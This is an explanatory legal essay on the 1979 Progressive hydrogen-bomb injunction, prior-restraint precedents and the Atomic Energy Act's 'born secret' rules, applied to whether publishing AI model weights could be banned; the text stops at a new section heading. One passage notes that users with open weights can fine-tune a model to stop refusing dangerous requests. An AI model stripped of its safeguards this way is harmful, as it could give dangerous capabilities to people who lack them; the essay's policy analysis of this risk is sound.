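# The Progressive hydrogen bomb case as precedent for banning the publication of AI model weights

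## What must a reader know about prior restraint and model weights?

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin barred The Progressive, a magazine, from printing technical details of how a hydrogen bomb works. The government had sued under the Atomic Energy Act, which makes nuclear weapons data secret. Warren granted the order in March 1979 because he thought publication could help other countries build the weapon sooner.

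Richard Parker, writing for Middle Tennessee State University in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, counts the Progressive case among a handful of American cases in which a court has forbidden a newspaper or magazine to publish a story. It is even rarer for a judge to block technical information because publishing it could lead to catastrophe, which is why the case comes up in arguments over artificial intelligence. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, discuss it as the one case that squarely tested the kind of secrecy they consider for AI research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal that would restrict some AI research, mentions it in a footnote as a missed chance for the Supreme Court to rule on nuclear secrecy. The judge's reasoning might extend to a ban on publishing the files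 that make up a dangerous AI model, but that depends partly on a much older body of law.

### Prior restraint and *Near v. Minnesota*

A prior restraint is a government order or rule that stops speech before publication, rather than punishing it afterwards. The plainest example is a court order against a newspaper. A rule that nobody may publish without a licence also counts, though Mark and Scher note that courts will accept some licensing schemes if they have safeguards such as clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a judge. The First Amendment to the U.S. Constitution forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech, or of the press", and courts presume that a prior restraint violates it unless the government shows otherwise.

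The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). A 1925 Minnesota statute let officials ask a court to close any "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" periodical as a public nuisance. In 1927 the county attorney in Minneapolis used it against The Saturday Press, a small paper that had accused the police chief of taking part in graft and claimed that a gangster ran the city's gambling and bootlegging. The trial court shut the paper down permanently. If its owner published similar material again, he risked up to a year in jail for contempt of court. His only defense under the statute was to satisfy a judge that his charges were true and that he had published them with good motives and for justifiable ends.

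The Supreme Court struck the statute down as applied to charges of official misconduct, by five votes to four according to the line-up in Oregon State University's *Press Freedoms*. Chief Justice Hughes, for the majority, called the procedure "the essence of censorship". He argued partly from history. England had abandoned press licensing, and the jurist William Blackstone had described the resulting liberty as the freedom to publish without permission, with legal responsibility afterwards for anything unlawful. Hughes also warned that if a legislature could make a publisher prove his truthfulness and motives to a judge, as Minnesota had, it could make him prove them to an administrative officer, and could decide which ends were justifiable. He conceded that a free press would sometimes do harm, but thought the remedy lay in libel suits and prosecutions after publication.

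Hughes did not make the rule absolute. He wrote that no one would question a wartime government's power to stop people from obstructing its recruiting, or to stop a newspaper from printing when troop ships will sail or "the number and location of troops". This narrow exception for national security is known as the Near exception, and the government relied on it in 1979. Hughes also mentioned obscenity and incitement to violence, but he added that none of these limits applied to The Saturday Press. The passage therefore had no effect on the outcome, and lawyers call such remarks dicta, which later courts may follow but do not have to. His national security examples all come from wartime, which left open whether a weapon could justify the same treatment in peacetime.

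### The Pentagon Papers case

The U.S. Supreme Court returned to prior restraint forty years later, in *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971). That June, The New York Times and then The Washington Post began publishing material from a classified Defense Department history of American decision-making on Vietnam. The government asked the courts to stop them. The justices heard argument on 26 June and ruled on 30 June.

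The ruling is three paragraphs long and unsigned. In it, the Court repeats that a prior restraint bears "a heavy presumption against its constitutional validity" and agrees with three lower courts that the government had failed to justify one. The Court does not explain what would be a sufficient justification, so a reader has to look for that in the separate opinions. Teaching American History's *New York Times Co. v. United States* explains that there were nine of these, six concurring and three dissenting.

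The six justices in the majority disagreed widely about when a court could block publication. Hugo Black and William Douglas would have allowed no injunction against the press. William Brennan would have allowed one only on proof that publication must "inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause something like the loss of a troop transport already at sea. He added that even if modern weapons justified suppressing information in peacetime when it would set off a nuclear holocaust, the government had not alleged that these papers would cause anything like that.

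The phrase that later courts and writers quote most comes from Potter Stewart's opinion, which Byron White joined. Stewart agreed with the executive branch about the harm in some of the documents, but he refused the injunction because he could not say that disclosure of any of them would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people". Read literally, this Stewart test is very hard to meet. A serious chance of damage falls short of "surely", and damage that depends on years of further work by someone else is hard to call direct or immediate, however bad it would be.

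The words come from two of the nine justices, and the Court did not adopt them. The September 2025 version of Mark and Scher's paper mistakenly presents the sentence as what the government must demonstrate and cites the unsigned ruling for it. In 1979, Judge Warren correctly attributed the test to "two Justices", but he added the word "grave" to the start of the list. Stewart had not used it there. The word appears in the standard the government proposed in 1971, "grave and irreparable danger", which White discussed and declined to apply.

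There is still a fair argument for treating Stewart's standard as a minimum, because Black, Douglas and Brennan would have demanded at least as much, and with Stewart and White that makes five votes. But Stewart was explaining why this injunction had to fail, and his sentence does not strictly imply that an injunction would be proper if the damage were certain. He also stressed that nobody had asked the Court to apply a specific law. He wrote that if Congress passed one authorizing such civil suits, the courts would have to decide whether it was constitutional.

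White developed this point in his own opinion, which Stewart joined. He was confident that publication would do substantial damage to public interests, but he voted against the injunction, "at least in the absence of express and appropriately limited congressional authorization". He also warned the newspapers that the government could still prosecute them after failing to get an injunction. Congress had made it a crime to publish classified information about codes and communications intelligence, for example, and White said he would have no difficulty upholding convictions under such laws on facts that would not justify a prior restraint.

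Thurgood Marshall thought the issue was who makes the law. In 1917 Congress had refused to let the president forbid the publication of defence information by proclamation, and Marshall would not let a court grant that power by injunction. He saw that an administration might prefer the courts because persuading one judge is easier than passing a statute, and enforcing a contempt order is easier than convincing a jury. In a footnote he listed other laws that punish disclosure, including the Atomic Energy Act, which has a special category of "Restricted Data".

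In the Pentagon Papers case, Justices White and Marshall objected that no statute authorized an injunction, which left open whether a court could block publication when Congress had authorized it. The government could point Judge Warren to such a statute in the 1979 Progressive case, because the Atomic Energy Act provides for injunctions as well as criminal penalties.

### Temporary orders and levels of scrutiny

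Both cases centered on temporary orders meant to block publication while the courts considered the dispute. A temporary restraining order lasts days and gives a judge time to hear the parties properly. In *United States v. New York Times Company* (1971), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York issued one that was to run until one o'clock that Saturday, and the judge said he was expressing no opinion on who was right. A preliminary injunction lasts until the court decides the whole case. To get one, the government must show that it is reasonably likely to win and that it will suffer irreparable harm without the order. The judge also considers the public interest and the harm to each side. In the Progressive case, Judge Warren issued a restraining order on 9 March 1979 and a preliminary injunction on 26 March.

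Even a temporary restraint can harm a publisher, since a story held for weeks may be worth little when it appears. Justice Brennan wrote in 1971 that every restraint in the Pentagon Papers litigation had violated the First Amendment, including those that only gave the courts time to consider the case.

Prior restraint concerns when the government intervenes, but courts also consider what a speech law targets, which determines how strictly they review it. A content-based law restricts speech because of its topic or viewpoint. It must pass strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and a law narrowly tailored to serve it. A content-neutral law regulates something else about the speech, typically its time, place or manner. Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to these laws, which must be substantially related to an important interest and leave people reasonable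 alternative ways to communicate.

Mark and Scher illustrate the difference between content-based and content-neutral rules with public service announcements. A ban on showing cannabis in them is content-based, while a ban on televising any of them after ten at night on local public channels is content-neutral. Rules about AI are harder to classify. A government might describe a rule against releasing a model that helps with biological weapons as a rule about what a machine can do, while a court might see it as a rule about forbidden information. Mark and Scher expect that a scheme for approving AI models would be partly content-based and partly content-neutral. This analysis assumes that publishing a model is speech, which they and others dispute.

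### Model weights and open-weight release

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT has an architecture, which is the arrangement of its calculations, and weights, which are numbers used in those calculations. Software, rather than a programmer, produces the weights. During training, it runs the model on enormous quantities of data and adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve the outputs. In a later step called inference, a computer converts a user's question into numbers, runs the calculations on them using the finished weights, and converts the result back into text.

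A typical model's weights consist of billions of numbers. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, describes them as "literally a multi-gigabyte-sized list of numbers" and compares them with the source code for a small model. Anyone who knows basic Python, a common programming language, can follow the code, but a skilled engineer who looks at the weights will learn almost nothing until they run the model or analyse it with other software. A reader must understand an article about a bomb to use it, whereas a computer can run weights whether or not anyone understands them.

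People can use a model without having its weights. Rozenshtein points out that most users reach models through the cloud. The company keeps the weights on its own servers, and users send requests and receive answers. This gives the company a good deal of control. It can block certain requests, keep records, close an account, change the model overnight, or withdraw it if something goes wrong.

In an open-weight release, the company publishes the file, and anyone can download it, run it and modify it, although the largest models require expensive hardware, bought or rented. Modification matters for safety because users can fine-tune the model, which means briefly training it further on new examples. If the developer trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, a user who has the weights can try to train it to stop refusing. Mark and Scher name adversarial fine-tuning as one way an openly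 released model could give dangerous capabilities to people who lack the resources to develop them.

A developer that regrets releasing a model's weights can remove the file from its website, but it cannot remove the copies other people have made. Each copy is exact, costs almost nothing to duplicate, and runs without any contact with the developer, so the developer cannot disable it. A corrected version reaches only the users who choose to install it. A court cannot easily help either, because an American judge's order does not reach every person with a copy, especially those abroad. Justice White raised a similar problem with paper documents in 1971. Publication had already begun and many people had access to the documents, so he thought the value of an injunction against "these or other newspapers" was "doubtful at best".

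Within hours of an upload, copies of model weights could be too widespread to recall. The threat of later punishment, the remedy the Court favored in *Near*, may deter a company from publishing, but it cannot retrieve the file. A government that wants to be sure of keeping weights out of circulation therefore has to act before their release, and if publishing weights is speech, that means a prior restraint.

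## What does the Atomic Energy Act make secret, and from what moment?

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the law the government used against The Progressive, defines a category of information called Restricted Data by its subject. Any information that fits the definition is secret unless the government has released it. The government has long applied the definition even to information that people worked out for themselves without ever seeing a government secret. Congress never clearly decided whether the Act covers such information, and some of the government's own lawyers doubted that it did.

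### Restricted Data and ordinary secrets

The Atomic Energy Act defines Restricted Data, in 42 U.S.C. § 2014(y), as "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (such as plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy. The definition covers data about civilian power reactors as well as bombs. It excludes only data that the government has "declassified or removed from the Restricted Data category" under section 2162. It has no exception for data that someone has already published or that a private person produced alone.

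The president sets the rules for ordinary government secrets by executive order, and an authorized official has to decide that particular information is confidential, secret or top secret. Under President Carter's 1978 order, which was in force in 1979, the test was whether disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security. Officials could not use that order to classify private research that drew on no classified information, unless the government acquired a proprietary interest in the product. In *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), the House Committee on Government Operations contrasted this system with the Atomic Energy Act, under which the subject matter alone makes information secret.

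Section 2162 governs how data leave the Restricted Data category. It directs the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency created in 1946 to run the nuclear program, to declassify whatever it can release without "undue risk to the common defense and security". The Department of Energy now makes these decisions. For data mainly about the military use of weapons, the Defense Department must agree, and the president settles disputes. The two departments can also move such data into the ordinary system for defense secrets. According to *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a history of the rules, this material was later called Formerly Restricted Data. The name is misleading because the material is still secret.

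Eric Fygi, the Energy Department's deputy general counsel, told the House Committee on Government Operations in 1980 that only officials of assistant secretary rank or higher could make an original decision to declassify information. Their juniors then applied that decision to individual documents. Fygi doubted that the department could reverse a proper decision, since thousands of documents might already have become public. But he thought a document marked unclassified by mistake was still secret. Representative Paul McCloskey, a Republican on the committee, believed that putting information on the shelves of a public library could be enough to declassify it. Fygi's view fits the definition better, because a mismarked document has not been declassified under section 2162. It also means that a library reader can pick up Restricted Data with no sign that it is secret.

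### The crime and the injunction

Merely having Restricted Data is not a crime. Energy Department witnesses confirmed this to the House Committee on Government Operations, and the committee added that private citizens did not have to submit such data for clearance. Separately, inventors in the field must apply for a patent or report the invention to the department.

The main crime is communicating Restricted Data. Section 2274 covers anyone who has such data, "lawfully or unlawfully", and "communicates, transmits, or discloses" it to any person. Section 2274(a) requires an intent to injure the United States or to secure an advantage to a foreign nation. Section 2274(b), which the government relied on in 1979, requires only "reason to believe such data will be utilized" for either purpose.

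This reason-to-believe requirement matters to journalists and scientists, who seldom want to help a foreign state but may well expect one to read their work. It is narrower than a plain ban on disclosure, because the person disclosing the data must have reason to believe that someone "will" use it, not just that someone could. But an "advantage to any foreign nation" need not harm the United States, and the nation could be an ally. McCloskey, who had been both a prosecutor and a defense lawyer, thought the government would struggle to prove either state of mind to a jury beyond a reasonable doubt.

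In 1979 the maximum penalties were life in prison and a $20,000 fine under section 2274(a), and ten years and a $10,000 fine under section 2274(b). Section 2277 also makes it an offense for government employees and contractors to pass Restricted Data to someone they know, or have reason to believe, is not authorized to receive it. That offense carries only a fine, but the prosecutor does not have to prove anything about injury or foreign advantage.

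Section 2280 lets the government act before publication. If the Commission judges that someone "is about to engage" in a violation, the Attorney General can ask a court for an injunction, which the court may grant if the Commission shows that a violation is coming. It is debatable whether this is the "express and appropriately limited" authorization that Justice White had found missing in the Pentagon Papers case. Section 2280 applies to every provision of the Act and every regulation under it, from reactor licensing to security rules, and does not mention publishing.

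### From wartime secrecy to the 1954 Act

Scientists began keeping nuclear research secret before the government did. According to *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, the physicist Leo Szilard began urging colleagues in February 1939 to hold back papers on uranium fission because he feared that Nazi Germany would build a bomb. By June 1940, a committee of American scientists was reviewing such papers before publication. One withheld paper showed that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made the same measurement incorrectly and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of.

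In early 1942 the Soviet physicist G. N. Flyorov noticed that the leading physicists in his field had stopped publishing in American and British journals. He concluded from their silence that the Americans had made their nuclear research secret, and he wrote to Stalin to urge work on a uranium bomb.

By then the U.S. government was taking over. The Army ran the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and kept even its existence secret. Richard Hewlett, the Energy Department's chief historian, traced the Act's approach to this experience in a study for the House Committee on Government Operations. Senator Brien McMahon's bill of December 1945, the first draft of the postwar law, would have abandoned that approach. It promised "free dissemination of basic scientific information" and would have let the new Commission restrict only technical information about how to put the science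 to use.

Early in 1946 the public learned of Soviet spying on atomic projects in the United States and Canada. McMahon's committee, already more cautious than the scientists, stopped trying to separate science from technique. It retitled the section from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information" and wrote the first definition of Restricted Data, which began, like today's, with "all data concerning". Data stayed in the category until the Commission found that publishing them would not harm "the common defense and security". Many members of the House wanted an even stricter bill, and one attempt to send it back to committee failed by only nine votes. The Act became law on 1 August 1946.

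The Commission inherited hundreds of thousands of secret documents and took more than a year to release a substantial amount of information. In August 1948 it declassified mathematics, instruments and most of the physical and biological sciences. It kept information on fission, weapons and the elements above atomic number 90 secret, so nobody could do unclassified work on uranium, plutonium or reactors.

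By 1953 American companies wanted to build reactors, and the Soviet Union had its own bomb. President Eisenhower told Congress in 1954 that some of the restrictions rested on an American monopoly that no longer existed. The new Act that August let companies use Restricted Data if they accepted the Commission's security rules. It also loosened the test for declassification, at least on paper, by requiring the Commission to find only that there was no "undue risk". But Congress left the definition of Restricted Data largely unchanged.

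Critics had asked for much more. In 1953 Oscar Ruebhausen, speaking for a New York bar committee, told Congress that atomic data should be "born free" outside specific categories such as weapons. A panel under Robert McKinney recommended something similar in 1956. The Commission replied that once it had declassified a subject, later discoveries in that subject were unclassified from the start. This limited the rule, but it helped only people who knew which subjects the Commission had declassified. Theodore Kenyon, a patent lawyer, testified in 1957 that nobody outside the declassification division knew for certain which subjects those were, and that outsiders "dare not publish an original thought". V. Lawrence Parsegian, a professor of nuclear engineering, complained at the same hearings that only a favored few could follow reactor research and contribute ideas to it.

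### Does "all data" include private data?

The phrase "born secret" is not in the Act. Ruebhausen used it at the 1953 hearings, where the Commission's director of classification also described reactor data as "'born' classified". The label covers both when data become secret and whose data are secret. The timing is fairly clear from the definition, because data on the listed subjects are restricted without any official acting first, and stay restricted until the government releases them. It is much less clear that the definition covers a private citizen's own ideas.

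The argument that the Act covers privately produced data starts from the words "all data", which are not limited by who produced the data. In 1947 Attorney General Tom Clark told the Commission he saw "considerable indication" that Congress meant to cover atomic development "whether under government sponsorship or otherwise". In 1946 Secretary of War Robert Patterson had told McMahon's committee that the Espionage Act did not prohibit people from communicating militarily valuable information that private persons had discovered or developed. The committee heard this before it wrote "all data", so it may well have meant to close that gap by including private work.

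Clark nevertheless thought the Act could be clearer, perhaps by adding "whatever the source or origin". The Commission forwarded his letter to the congressional committee on atomic energy, but Congress did nothing.

In 1965, Wayne Barrett, a lawyer in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, made the most detailed case for a narrower reading. He thought control over private data was such a drastic step that Congress would have mentioned it when it set out the reasons for the Act's other domestic controls. He also pointed to provisions about contractors, licensees and data that people received through activities the Act authorized, which looked to him like rules for the government's program and the companies working with it. But he admitted that the definition and some of the criminal provisions could include private data if read alone.

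The New York City Bar Association's atomic energy committee argued in 1967 that Congress had never faced the question, because important private research began only after the 1954 Act. Under the 1946 Act the government had a monopoly on nuclear materials and facilities, so "all data" may have been a natural way to describe what the government already held. The association called the definition "fragile support" for so large a restriction on private rights, and thought the regulations the Commission was then proposing were unconstitutional in any case.

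The broad reading is stronger on the text alone. Many of Barrett's points concern the Commission's power to regulate private data, but section 2274 forbids disclosure directly, without the need for a regulation. The history supports the broad reading less strongly because it shows no clear decision by Congress to restrict private citizens' own work. A court worried about the First Amendment could cite the lack of such a decision as a reason to read the Act narrowly.

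The Commission itself never settled the matter. In 1960 several companies wanted to work on the gas centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium that might fit in small, easily hidden plants. The next year the Commission extended its permit rules to these companies, whether or not they wanted government data. In 1964 its staff drafted a wider regulation that would require a permit for anyone who wished to share privately produced Restricted Data. Justice Department lawyers accepted the plan in 1966 on condition that the Commission remove the references to criminal penalties. After two rounds of public comment the commissioners were still unconvinced, and in January 1969 they sent the legal questions out for more study. The Commission never issued the regulation and went back to signing contracts that involved no money, in which companies agreed to protect the data. This avoided the legal question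 because the companies accepted the restrictions voluntarily.

Even physicists who knew the field did not always have the broad reading in mind. DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues (1981) recalled in *Born Secret* that two of them had felt free to advise Howard Morland, who wrote the Progressive article, because they had no access to secret information about hydrogen bombs and "therefore could reveal nothing classified". If private ideas can be born secret, that conclusion is wrong, because a physicist could create Restricted Data by working out how a weapon functions.

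### Private work that the government has classified

The best-known example of the broad reading is SILEX, a laser process for enriching uranium that an Australian company developed. Secrecy News, a publication of the Federation of American Scientists, corrected its initial report that this was the only time the government had used the Act to classify privately generated information. Andrew Weston-Dawkes, the director of the Energy Department's Office of Classification, remembered at least one other case, which involved a technology similar to atomic vapor laser isotope separation, another way of enriching uranium. Bryan Siebert, a former director of the office, recalled that the government also classified some laser fusion technology from a private company, KMS Fusion, in the early 1970s.

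Records from the time support Siebert. In late 1969 KMS Industries, a Michigan research group, consulted the Commission about using lasers to start fusion reactions in small pellets of fuel, work that might also help a weapon designer. Keith Brueckner of KMS Fusion applied for a patent on such pellets in July 1970. According to the House Committee on Government Operations, the application was Restricted Data from the day it was filed until the government declassified it in 1974.

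The committee's figures suggest many more cases than the two directors remembered. In 1979 the Energy Department renewed secrecy orders, which block publication of a patent application, on 76 privately owned applications. The department told the committee that it sponsored such orders on private applications only if they contained Restricted Data, so by its own account all 76 did. Some of the inventors may have had access to government secrets earlier in their careers, so some of the 76 may not be purely independent discoveries.

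Information can be secret from birth even if the government doesn't know it exists. In 1972 the Commission published a notice telling "any person" working on isotope separation, the step that enriches uranium, to contact it after demonstrating a process. The Commission would then advise on classification. Under the broad reading, the official's decision only confirms that the information was already secret, but the inventor may not learn this until the decision is made.

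Secrecy News distinguishes new inventions like these from disputes over books and articles, including Morland's, where the government had already produced and classified the information. Student bomb designs mostly raise the same issue as the articles. John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, became famous in the 1970s for designing an atomic bomb on paper, and popular accounts say that the FBI took his work. His story is poor evidence of how the Act works, because even if the FBI did take the design, that would not show that anyone had classified it as Restricted Data, and neither Weston-Dawkes nor Siebert mentioned Phillips among the cases they recalled.

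The experience of Dmitri Rotow, a Harvard student, is better evidence. According to McCloskey's additional views to the report of the House Committee on Government Operations, in May 1978 Rotow found a document about a weapon design in the public library at Los Alamos and wrote a paper on it, which the Energy Department then classified. He went back a year later to see what else was available and copied another document, and a librarian discovered that someone had declassified it by mistake. McCloskey counted nine people, six of them government employees, whose letters or papers the department had classified although the writers believed the contents were already public. Four Argonne scientists, for example, had written to a senator to complain about misuse of the classification system. The department declassified that letter the day before a House hearing on the subject.

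### The 1980 House report and later amendments

After nine months of inquiry, the House Committee on Government Operations made no formal findings on Restricted Data. Officials had refused to answer many questions while the Progressive litigation and a criminal inquiry continued, and newly released court documents had not reached the committee by its deadline. The committee published a factual account and promised findings and recommendations in a later report. But it wrote that its inquiry cast doubt on the "fitness and fairness" of classification practices. The Energy Department defended the born-secret rule as vital against nuclear proliferation and terrorism, and opposed any major overhaul of the Act's enforcement provisions.

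McCloskey's bill to amend the Act would have removed lawfully published data, and anything derived from them, from the definition of Restricted Data. It would also have protected private citizens from punishment unless they specifically intended to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Floyd Abrams, a press lawyer who testified at the hearings, also favored an exception for public information. He wanted the exception to depend on how widely known the information was, not on whether the government had formally declassified it.

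Congress did not adopt these changes. The definition still covers "all data" on the listed subjects, and the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data* section still includes the reason-to-believe offense. The maximum prison terms for disclosure are the same as when the government sued The Progressive, and Congress had already removed the death penalty in 1969. In 1999 it raised the fines, which are now up to $100,000 under section 2274(a) and $50,000 under section 2274(b). It also added civil penalties of up to $100,000 for each breach of the Energy Department's rules on safeguarding Restricted Data.

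## Why did the court stop the article?

Judge Warren thought the article could help another country build a hydrogen bomb sooner, and that nobody could undo the damage if he wrongly let the magazine publish it. He decided less than three weeks after the government sued, relying on written evidence from scientists who disagreed about how much of the article was secret and how much harm it could do.

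### From the manuscript to the restraining order

The Progressive was a left-leaning political monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, with a circulation of about 40,000. In 1978 its editors asked Howard Morland, a freelance writer, to investigate secrecy in the nuclear weapons program. Morland was a former Air Force officer who had taken only a few science courses in college. According to DeVolpi and colleagues, he spent six months reading, interviewing officials and visiting weapons plants and museums, and the Energy Department arranged his visits as a reporter. He wanted to show that the program's most famous secret, how a hydrogen bomb works, was no longer secret. He argued that if he could work it out, foreign governments could too, and that secrecy mainly kept Americans out of the debate over nuclear weapons.

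In February 1979 the magazine sent drafts to outside reviewers. One of them, a graduate student, gave his copy to George Rathjens, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Rathjens phoned the editors and urged them not to print the article. When they refused, he gave the draft to the Energy Department and told the editors he had.

The editors then sent the department a copy themselves. According to the findings of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, it arrived on 27 February with a letter from Samuel Day, the managing editor, asking officials to check the article's technical accuracy. The officials decided that a significant portion of it was Restricted Data. On 1 March the department's general counsel telephoned Day and Erwin Knoll, the editor, and asked them not to publish. The next day Duane Sewell, an assistant secretary of energy,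 met them, said the department objected only to the secret portions, and offered to help rewrite those. On 7 March the magazine's lawyer replied that it would publish the article unless the government promptly obtained a restraining order.

The government sued on 8 March. The judge in Madison disqualified himself, and the case went to Warren in Milwaukee, who held a hearing on 9 March. DeVolpi and colleagues quote him as saying from the bench that he would want to think "a long hard time before I gave the hydrogen bomb to Idi Amin", then the dictator of Uganda. He also compared the article to a recipe for a do-it-yourself bomb. He did not think a delay alone would do the magazine much harm, so he issued the temporary restraining order.

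Many newspapers accepted this at first. The New York Times wrote on 11 March that a week or two of restraint on a monthly magazine seemed "a tolerable price". James Schlesinger, the secretary of energy, had been phoning editors at several large papers to win them over. When one asked whether he was worried about the precedent or the article itself, he answered that either would be sufficient. By 25 March the Times had changed its position and was arguing that the government had failed to prove its case.

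### The scientists and the secretaries

Warren moved the next hearing from 16 March to 26 March so that both sides could file more evidence, which they did in affidavits (sworn written statements). No lawyer cross-examined the experts, and the government filed some of its evidence in secret and opposed giving the defendants access to it.

The article was 3,350 words long, according to Time's *A judge uses "prior restraint"*. The government wanted to delete about a fifth of it, claiming that these passages revealed three secret concepts. *The United States vs. The Progressive*, which the magazine printed that May, contains excerpts from the public affidavits. In one of them, a physicist counted just eleven lines that described the basic secret.

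Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate who had led the theoretical work on the first atomic bombs, impressed Warren more than any other government witness. Bethe had also chaired a panel that assessed other countries' nuclear weapons. He said that the article contained technical errors but correctly described the essential design and operation of the weapon. He did not believe that scientists outside government weapons programs knew these concepts. He thought that getting from the published sources to Morland's account would take "extensive analysis and creativity," and that publishing the account would substantially speed up weapons programs abroad.

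Jack Rosengren, a weapons physicist and government consultant, said nothing in print correctly described the type of design used in American weapons. The heads of the two nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, also supported the government. Roger Batzel of Livermore said he reviewed all the public literature on the subject and was certain he would have noticed if the data had appeared before.

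Three Cabinet secretaries also gave evidence, but not all of them could judge the physics. Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, was a physicist who had once run the Livermore laboratory. Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, admitted that he lacked the technical competence to assess the article and was relying on the other affidavits. He could explain why the spread of hydrogen bombs would be bad for the United States, which the magazine did not dispute, but he could add nothing on whether the article would help them spread.

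On the other side, Theodore Postol, a physicist at Argonne National Laboratory with no experience of weapons research, said the article contained nothing beyond common knowledge among scientists. He said a competent physicist who had seen a published encyclopedia article could reach the same conclusions "not within years, but within hours". The government classified a second affidavit in which he explained how.

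Postol's claim about common knowledge was too strong. He was one of the four Argonne scientists, DeVolpi and colleagues, who had reviewed Morland's draft in February. They admit that it contained a couple of concepts that had not occurred to them. They add that none of them had ever tried to work out how such a weapon functions, and they thought any competent physicist who tried would probably succeed. That is a claim about what physicists could discover, but Postol was also saying that they already knew it.

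Ray Kidder was a better witness for the magazine because he had worked on the design of hydrogen bombs as a senior physicist at Livermore. The government complained that the magazine's scientists were not weapon designers, which was true of Postol but not of Kidder. Kidder called Rosengren's affidavit misleading and partly wrong. His colleague Hugh DeWitt agreed that a physicist could deduce the article's main ideas from public information.

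Five university physicists filed similar affidavits, but none of them could legally read the article. The Justice Department had denied three of them security clearances before the hearing, and the other two declined clearances on principle. They could therefore tell the court what physicists generally knew but not whether Morland had gone further. The government, a party to the case, was also deciding which of its opponent's experts could see the main piece of evidence.

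Both groups of scientists had trouble judging how easy the ideas were to find. One of the magazine's witnesses pointed out that people who work with classified information may struggle to tell what an outsider could deduce, because they already know the answer. The same is true of a physicist who has read Morland's draft and then shows how to reach its conclusions from published books. A fairer test would have been to give the published material to capable physicists who had not seen the article or any classified work, but neither side reported doing this.

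The American Civil Liberties Union, which filed a brief as an outside party, asked Warren to appoint an independent panel of experts. The government objected that the dispute was "not factual but judgmental". Warren decided that a panel would only add more opinions. He may have been right about the risk of proliferation, which depends partly on guesses about foreign governments. But whether a concept had already appeared in print was a factual question that independent physicists could have helped him answer.

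### The mediation offer

Warren preferred a settlement, an idea he took from another outside brief, by the Federation of American Scientists, whose members included half of America's Nobel laureates. The federation had urged the magazine to consider the damage it could do to non-proliferation and press freedom. Its director, Jeremy Stone, thought the two sides could satisfy their interests without a ruling. The federation also expected similar disputes over other technologies, such as recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different sources. That technique might one day reveal means of destruction that nobody ought to publish, and also raise policy issues that the public badly needed to discuss.

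Stone had not read Morland's article, and DeVolpi and colleagues suspect that both sides had led him to imagine something close to a blueprint. His advice to compromise made more sense for a blueprint than for the draft DeVolpi's group had reviewed, which they say contained none of the quantities needed to build a bomb.

On the morning of 26 March, Warren announced he was ready to grant the injunction, but he gave the parties until two o'clock to consider mediation. He would appoint a panel of two senior weapons scientists and two people from the media, chosen from names the parties suggested, with a respected lawyer or retired judge as chair. They would have ten days to discuss the deletions. If the parties still disagreed, he would issue the injunction, so the magazine could avoid one only by agreeing to cut something.

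The magazine refused. Its lawyer, Earl Munson, told the court that the editors did not regard their First Amendment rights as negotiable, according to *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* (1979), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press. Warren said he was disappointed and had hoped to avoid a situation that might set "a dangerous precedent". He then issued the preliminary injunction and ordered the magazine to account for every copy of the article and keep its notes and recordings in a safe place.

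The injunction covered only the Restricted Data in the manuscript. The Progressive could still print the rest, including Morland's criticism of secrecy, and say what it liked about nuclear policy. The editors objected that the technical passages were the evidence for that criticism. An article claiming the secret was easy to find would be much less convincing without showing what Morland had found.

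### Was the information already public?

The defendants argued that Morland had used only public information, so publishing his article could not give a foreign country any advantage. The government replied that some of the information had never appeared in print and that no one had published the rest in this combination. Warren agreed, finding that the article contained concepts "vital to the operation of the bomb" that were not in the public realm, and that it was more comprehensive, accurate and detailed than anything in the public literature.

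DeVolpi and colleagues point out that Warren took much of this finding from Rosengren's affidavit. The wording is almost identical, except that Rosengren called the article a "summary" and Warren called it an "analysis". A judge may adopt an expert's conclusion, but Warren did not mention Kidder, who had directly disputed Rosengren's affidavit, or explain why he preferred Rosengren.

Warren also wrote that even if some of the information was public, Morland had needed skill to choose the relevant facts, ask the right questions and make educated guesses. To show that a capable person could learn something from public material that was not obvious to others, he gave the example of the British physicist G. I. Taylor, who had calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in Life magazine.

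The example also helps the magazine, because if Taylor could do this with a photograph, a foreign weapons program could assign several physicists to study the open literature. Goodale (1979), a New York Times executive and lawyer, made a broader objection in *‘Born Classified’*, published three days before the injunction. He argued that all invention combines facts that are already public, so the government's theory would let it claim any new idea about nuclear weapons. The defendants also quoted Judge Learned Hand, who had written in an espionage case that a foreign country gains no legally relevant advantage when someone condenses and rearranges public information.

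Bethe and Kidder later discussed this disagreement in letters. In May 1979 Kidder wrote that a foreign study group would certainly find the relevant articles and deduce the secret once it put them side by side. Bethe replied that he and Kidder differed over whether to consider the articles separately or together. Hand's view seems too strict here, since putting scattered facts together can save real work. But a reader who could find and combine the articles as easily as Kidder expected would gain little from Morland's article.

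In June Warren weakened his finding. He refused to lift the injunction, but in a secret appendix to that order, quoted by DeVolpi and colleagues, he wrote that in March he had found public information on "possibly two of the key concepts". He was therefore sure of the secrecy of only one of the three. His March findings did not disclose this, and referred to vital "concepts", in the plural, that were missing from the public realm.

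### Would it help anyone build a bomb?

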